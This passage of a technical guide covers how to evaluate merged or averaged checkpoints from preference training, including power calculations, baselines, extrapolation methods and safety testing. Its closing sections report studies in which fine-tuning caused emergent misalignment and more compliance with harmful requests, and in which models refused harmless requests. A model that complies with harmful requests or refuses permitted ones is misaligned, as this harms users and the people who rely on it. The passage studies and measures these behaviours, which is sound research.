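Before merging, a developer should score every saved checkpoint and plot the scores against the training step and, separately, against KL divergence from the SFT model. The developer can estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the checkpoint and averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ over them.

| Pattern in the plots | Likely cause | What to try |
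|---|---|---|
| Scores jump between neighbouring checkpoints while KL barely changes | Scatter, or noise in the evaluation | Average neighbouring checkpoints |
| Scores fall steadily as KL grows, at a similar KL in every run | Drift towards a flawed objective | Stop earlier, or move back towards the SFT model |
| Scores rise and fall in a regular cycle | Oscillation between rounds | Average over a whole cycle |
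| Scores are still rising at the end | No degradation yet | Train for longer |

The next step is to plot the merged model's quality against its KL, alongside the checkpoints. If it falls on the checkpoints' curve, a single checkpoint at the same KL would have done as well. If it falls clearly above the curve, averaging has probably cancelled some scatter.

A training curve may be jagged only because of the evaluation, since each score depends on the answers the model happened to generate. Generating and scoring new answers from a few checkpoints shows how large this effect is. A smooth curve can also mislead, since, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a training curve reuses the same questions at every step and so does not show how much the result would change with different questions.

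### Splitting the data three ways

The developer needs one set of prompts for preference training, another for fitting the weights and a third for the final comparison. All other choices, including the window, the entropy coefficient and the best single checkpoint, should be made using the fitting set. Several preference pairs often share a prompt, so the developer should split the data by prompt. In iterative DPO, the fitting and test prompts must stay out of every training round.

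Without a separate test set, the selected merge will look better than it is. If a developer compares six equally good merges on 1,000 prompts, with win rates near 65% and independent errors, the winner's score will be 1.9 points too high on average, or 2.8 points with twenty merges. The overestimate is smaller when all the merges answer the same prompts, because they share part of the error.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) combined the parameters of two trained code-writing models to make new ones, and used a coding benchmark to select pools of five. With 250 attempts per problem, the best pool improved the success rate on that benchmark by 3.3% over the best single model. On newer problems, pools selected on the old ones helped only with enough attempts and submissions. Pools selected on the newer problems did better.

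### Baselines for a merge with learned weights

| Comparison model | What a win over it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Merging is better than doing nothing |
| Best single checkpoint | Merging does more than early stopping |
| Uniform average of the same window | Unequal weights help |
| Random weights with the same entropy | The data favoured the right checkpoints |
| New run with a lower learning rate | Merging is better than taking smaller steps |
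| New run with a stronger KL penalty | Merging is better than keeping the policy closer to its anchor |

Random weights should be as uneven as the learned ones, because unevenness affects how much averaging reduces scatter. Shuffling the learned weights among the checkpoints keeps the unevenness the same. For example, weights of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.46 have an entropy of 1.05 and a sum of squares of 0.37 in any order.

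Three checkpoints can be ordered in only six ways, so the learned order would come top by luck one time in six. Five checkpoints allow 120 orders, which makes the test much stronger. A fixed rule that favours recent checkpoints is also worth including as a control, since *TPMM-DPO*'s experiments lacked one.

How much work these comparisons take depends on how the developer uses the merge. If the merge is the final model, the developer only has to evaluate the first four baselines. If it serves as a reference model, the developer has to do a separate training run for every alternative merge.

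The last two baselines always need new runs, and they can be strong. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Early stopping avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90%.

In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a KL penalty consistently reduced misalignment on general prompts, but the models also learned less of the narrow behaviour they were being trained on. A stronger KL penalty might likewise make a preference-trained model lose more of the improvement that people wanted.

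Both studies concern narrow fine-tuning, so the best settings for preference training could differ. A developer who tries six merges should also try about six learning rates or penalties, since a single untuned alternative would be too easy to beat.

### How many prompts the comparison needs

Suppose two models have win rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ against the same opponent, and each answers its own set of prompts. The number of prompts needed per model is

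$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size. At win rates near 65%, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 8,900 prompts per model. Detecting a 4.7-point difference, the size *TPMM-DPO* reports between learned and uniform weights, takes about 1,600.

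With the 1,000 prompts in that experiment, an unpaired test has about 60% power to detect a true gap of 4.7 points and only 15% power to detect one of 2 points. The observed gap must reach about 4.2 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 2 points, any significant result in favour of learned weights would therefore show a gap at least twice as large as the true one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating power in this way before an evaluation, and comparing models by the difference in their scores on each question. Pairing the scores removes the variation caused by some prompts being easier for both models. If $d$ is the share of prompts on which one model wins against the common opponent and the other loses, the expression in square brackets becomes $d-(p_1-p_2)^2$.

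| Share of prompts with different outcomes | Prompts for a 2-point gap | Prompts for a 4.7-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, as for unrelated outcomes | 8,900 | 1,600 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 700 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 350 |

Merges of the same checkpoints should often agree, which makes pairing useful. Wang found that pairing typically halves the variance, roughly, across many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. At that rate, the two gaps would need about 4,500 and 800 prompts. Win rates from a judge may follow a different pattern, so a small pilot should measure $d$ directly. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, runs paired tests on a table of per-prompt results.

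Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the noise further. The variance of a paired difference comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the randomness of the answers, and averaging $k$ answers per prompt divides only the answer variance by $k$. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions is typically less than half that from the answers. If it is exactly half, four answers per prompt cut the total variance by 60%. The 2-point comparison then needs 1,800 prompts instead of 4,500, but each model has to generate about 7,100 answers. This is worthwhile when good prompts are scarcer than computing time.

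Neighbouring checkpoints can also supply the repeated answers. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This method averages scores, not parameters, so it compares the training methods but doesn't test a merged model.

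### Training seeds and a second judge

A developer cannot tell whether a result would recur in another training run by testing on more prompts. Suppose the gain from merging varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run, the standard error is at least 2 points, however many prompts the developer uses. Five runs reduce that minimum to 0.9 points, but with so few runs the average gain must still be about 2.5 points to be statistically significant.

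When a merge becomes the final model, the developer should calculate the gain within each run and then average the gains, so that differences in overall quality between runs cancel. When the merge is used as a reference model, the training runs themselves diverge, so more of that variation remains.

How much the random seed matters depends on the benchmark. Wang compared training runs that differed only in their seed and found significant differences more often than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark, but less often on another benchmark.

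A second judge helps to detect preferences that only the first one has. If learned weights beat a uniform average under only one judge, the developer should read the responses on which the judges disagree. Two language-model judges can share a bias, such as favouring long answers, so people should still label some of the responses.

Random judging errors also raise the number of prompts needed. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of comparisons, whichever model wrote the response, a true gap of 4.7 points shrinks to 3.8. Detecting it then takes about 1.6 times as many prompts as with a judge that makes no errors, and about 2.8 times as many if the error rate is 20%.

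Reported error bars often leave out such sources of noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A gap reported as two standard errors would then be only 0.8 to 1.2 standard errors. A simple check is to run the whole comparison repeatedly on two sets of answers from the same model. If more than about 5% of the runs show a significant difference, the error bars are too narrow.

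### When averaging did not help

Averaging late checkpoints works poorly if the model is still improving. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose answers were checked automatically. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the last of the 19 checkpoints, at step 3,600, scored highest, with 50.83%. A uniform average of the checkpoints from steps 3,200, 3,400 and 3,600 also scored 50.83%, while an average of six checkpoints going back to step 2,600 scored 49.17%.

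Their own method, SURGE, combines two checkpoints differently. It takes an accurate checkpoint, called the anchor, and another that writes shorter answers, called the donor. For each weight matrix, it computes how much training changed the anchor ($\Delta_a$) and the donor ($\Delta_b$) from their common starting point. A singular value decomposition then ranks the directions of the anchor's change by size. The merged model keeps the anchor's change in the leading directions and takes the donor's change elsewhere:

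$$\Delta_{\text{merged}} = \Delta_b + U_kU_k^{\top}(\Delta_a-\Delta_b)V_kV_k^{\top},$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the $k$ leading directions on the two sides of the matrix.

For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix has zeros off the diagonal, and training changed its diagonal entries by 4 and 1 in the anchor and by 2 and 3 in the donor. With $k = 1$, SURGE keeps the anchor's largest change, the 4 in the first entry, and takes the donor's 3 for the second, whereas a uniform average gives 3 and 2. No weighted average of the two checkpoints gives 4 and 3, even with negative weights, because the point (4, 3) is not on the line through (4, 1) and (2, 3).

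SURGE scored 54.17% on AIME24. Each model answered each of the 30 problems four times, so each of the 120 answers is worth 0.83 points. SURGE therefore beat the best checkpoint by four answers, and the six-checkpoint average fell behind by two. The spread across the four rounds of answers implies a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between SURGE and the anchor, which is larger than the gain. In a control experiment, four merges that used the same recipe with randomly chosen directions still ranged from 45.00% to 50.83%.

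The wider results are more encouraging. SURGE beat the anchor on all nine mathematics benchmarks for this model, by 2.08 points on average, and on eight of nine for another model. But Yang and colleagues had used their mathematical experiments to choose how much of the anchor's change to keep. They fixed that choice before testing a 7-billion-parameter coding model. SURGE scored 83.7% on HumanEval+ with that model, compared with 82.8% for the best checkpoint, and only equalled the anchor on MBPP+. The 0.9-point lead on HumanEval+ is small, given that keeping slightly fewer directions lowered SURGE's score to 81.1% and keeping slightly more lowered it to 83.2%.

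The plain averages also had little chance to help. The run had no late degradation for them to repair, and its learning rate of one millionth probably left little scatter to cancel. More worryingly, an equal mix of the anchor and donor scored 44.17%, lower than either checkpoint alone. In a bowl-shaped region, the mix should at least match their mean score of 49.17%. The two checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart and may have been too different to average, but 120 answers are too few to be sure.

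### Extrapolating past the trained model

If training stopped too soon, a developer can try moving the parameters further in the same direction. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call this method ExPO. It computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_{\text{SFT}}),$$

which gives the trained model a weight of $1+\alpha$ and the SFT model a weight of $-\alpha$. For a small α, quality changes by about α times its slope in this direction at the trained model. Extrapolation therefore helps if quality is still rising there, and moving back helps if it has started to fall.

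If the SFT model is at 0 on a line, the trained model is at 1, and quality falls with the squared distance from an optimum at 1.3, then extrapolating with α = 0.3 is ideal. Any positive α below 0.6 improves the model, while a larger one overshoots enough to make it worse. If the optimum is at 0.8 instead, the best merge gives the SFT model 20% of the weight.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested ExPO on twelve open models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. They tried five values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 and chose among them with a reward model that had not been used to train those models. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for all twelve, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The two models trained with iterative DPO improved from 24.0% to 26.4% and from 36.0% to 37.8%. Averaging these models with their SFT versions would probably have lowered their scores.

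In a controlled experiment with DPO, the benefit of merging depended on the amount of training data. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which started at 8.7% for the SFT model.

| Share of preference data used | DPO | DPO with ExPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 |

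The models trained on less data gained most, as the theory suggests, although the gains do not shrink steadily as the amount of data grows. Extrapolation also amplifies any flaws learned in training. For example, ExPO raised one 20-billion-parameter model's ordinary win rate by 10.1 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 2.4. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from longer answers.

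Zheng, Chambon and colleagues showed that extrapolation can change a model's behaviour without changing its overall score. They trained one programming model with a loose reward, which checked programs only on small inputs, and another with a strict reward, which used all the tests. They combined the two as $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$. For α between −0.5 and 1.5, the share of hard problems solved barely changed. But as α rose, fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers. At extreme values, the models often used up their output limit before producing a valid program.

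The stable score also hid changes in which problems the models solved. Across the range of α, the models always solved 24.4% of the hard problems, never solved 28.5%, and solved the other 47.2% only at some values of α. A developer testing a merge should therefore record the type of each failure as well as the overall score.

The two programming models differed only in their reward, so the line between them reflected that difference. Two checkpoints from one preference run differ in everything the policy learned between them, including mistakes. Testing a small step in each direction takes little compute and shows whether to average back or extrapolate, provided the final test uses different prompts.

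### Refusals, truthfulness and other safety behaviour

Researchers have measured only a few alignment properties after merging. Yu and Choi tested truthfulness and the recognition of toxic statements, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier measured toxicity and calibration. More direct evidence on refusals comes from supervised fine-tuning, where even harmless training data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

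Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained three chat models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They compared standard fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate, batch size and other settings, and a method based on an EMA of the parameters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the AdvBench and WildJailbreak test sets that each model complied with. Higher scores are better in the last two columns.

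| Model and method | AdvBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, standard | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 | 32.6 |
| Llama 7B, tuned | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 7B, EMA | 2.5 | 37.3 | 80.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen 3B, standard | 63.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen 3B, tuned | 13.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 3B, EMA | 3.1 | 70.6 | 87.6 | 65.6 |
| Phi 3B, standard | 49.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 37.3 |
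| Phi 3B, tuned | 18.3 | 65.7 | 77.6 | 40.6 |
| Phi 3B, EMA | 1.5 | 49.4 | 78.6 | 62.2 |

Better settings account for most of the improvement on AdvBench, so the baselines should include a tuned run. The EMA method still did better than tuning on every measure except WildJailbreak for Qwen. Its lead on AdvBench is only 11 of 520 requests on Llama, but on the other two models it is much too large to be due to chance.

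It is less clear that averaging caused these gains. The previous average has a weight of 0.1 in the main text, but 0.25 in a comparison of settings. Even at 0.25, the parameters in an ordinary exponential moving average are on average only a third of a step old, and after ten steps the original model has about a millionth of the weight. Such an average is almost the same as the latest checkpoint, so it should have little effect. The averaged parameters may instead feed back into training and hold the model near its starting point, but the published formula doesn't show whether they do.

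A simpler experiment supports moving the fine-tuned weights back towards the original model. When Kim, Kwak and colleagues merged the two models, harmful compliance fell as the original's share rose to a half, while instruction-following stayed fairly steady. Limiting parameter changes during training can also help. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), freezing half the parameters that mattered most for safety cut a measure of unsafe behaviour under attack from 53.8 to 18.4.

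In these experiments, the starting model was already safe, and fine-tuning weakened its refusals. But preference training is often the stage that teaches a model to refuse, so averaging with early checkpoints could weaken refusals. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) examines a related risk, that misaligned behaviour survives when merging dilutes the training that caused it, and notes that merging has been studied much less in this context than methods that edit a model's internal activity.

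A safety test should measure refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

*SafeStart* (2026), which studies how a method for running large models faster affects safety, offers a useful template for such tests. It uses two automatic judges. Two people who did not know the experimental condition also labelled 587 responses and agreed on 97.3% of them. Rerunning unchanged models altered the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 2.75 points. The study treats a change as equivalent to zero only if its 90% confidence interval lies within 3 points of zero, which is stricter than finding no significant difference.

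If 5% of responses are harmful both before and after merging, an unpaired test needs about 900 requests per model for an 80% chance of confirming that the two rates differ by less than 3 percentage points. That margin would still allow the harmful rate to rise by more than half, from 5% to nearly 8%. A 1-point margin is more suitable for a model that rarely complies with harmful requests, but it requires about 8,100 requests per model.
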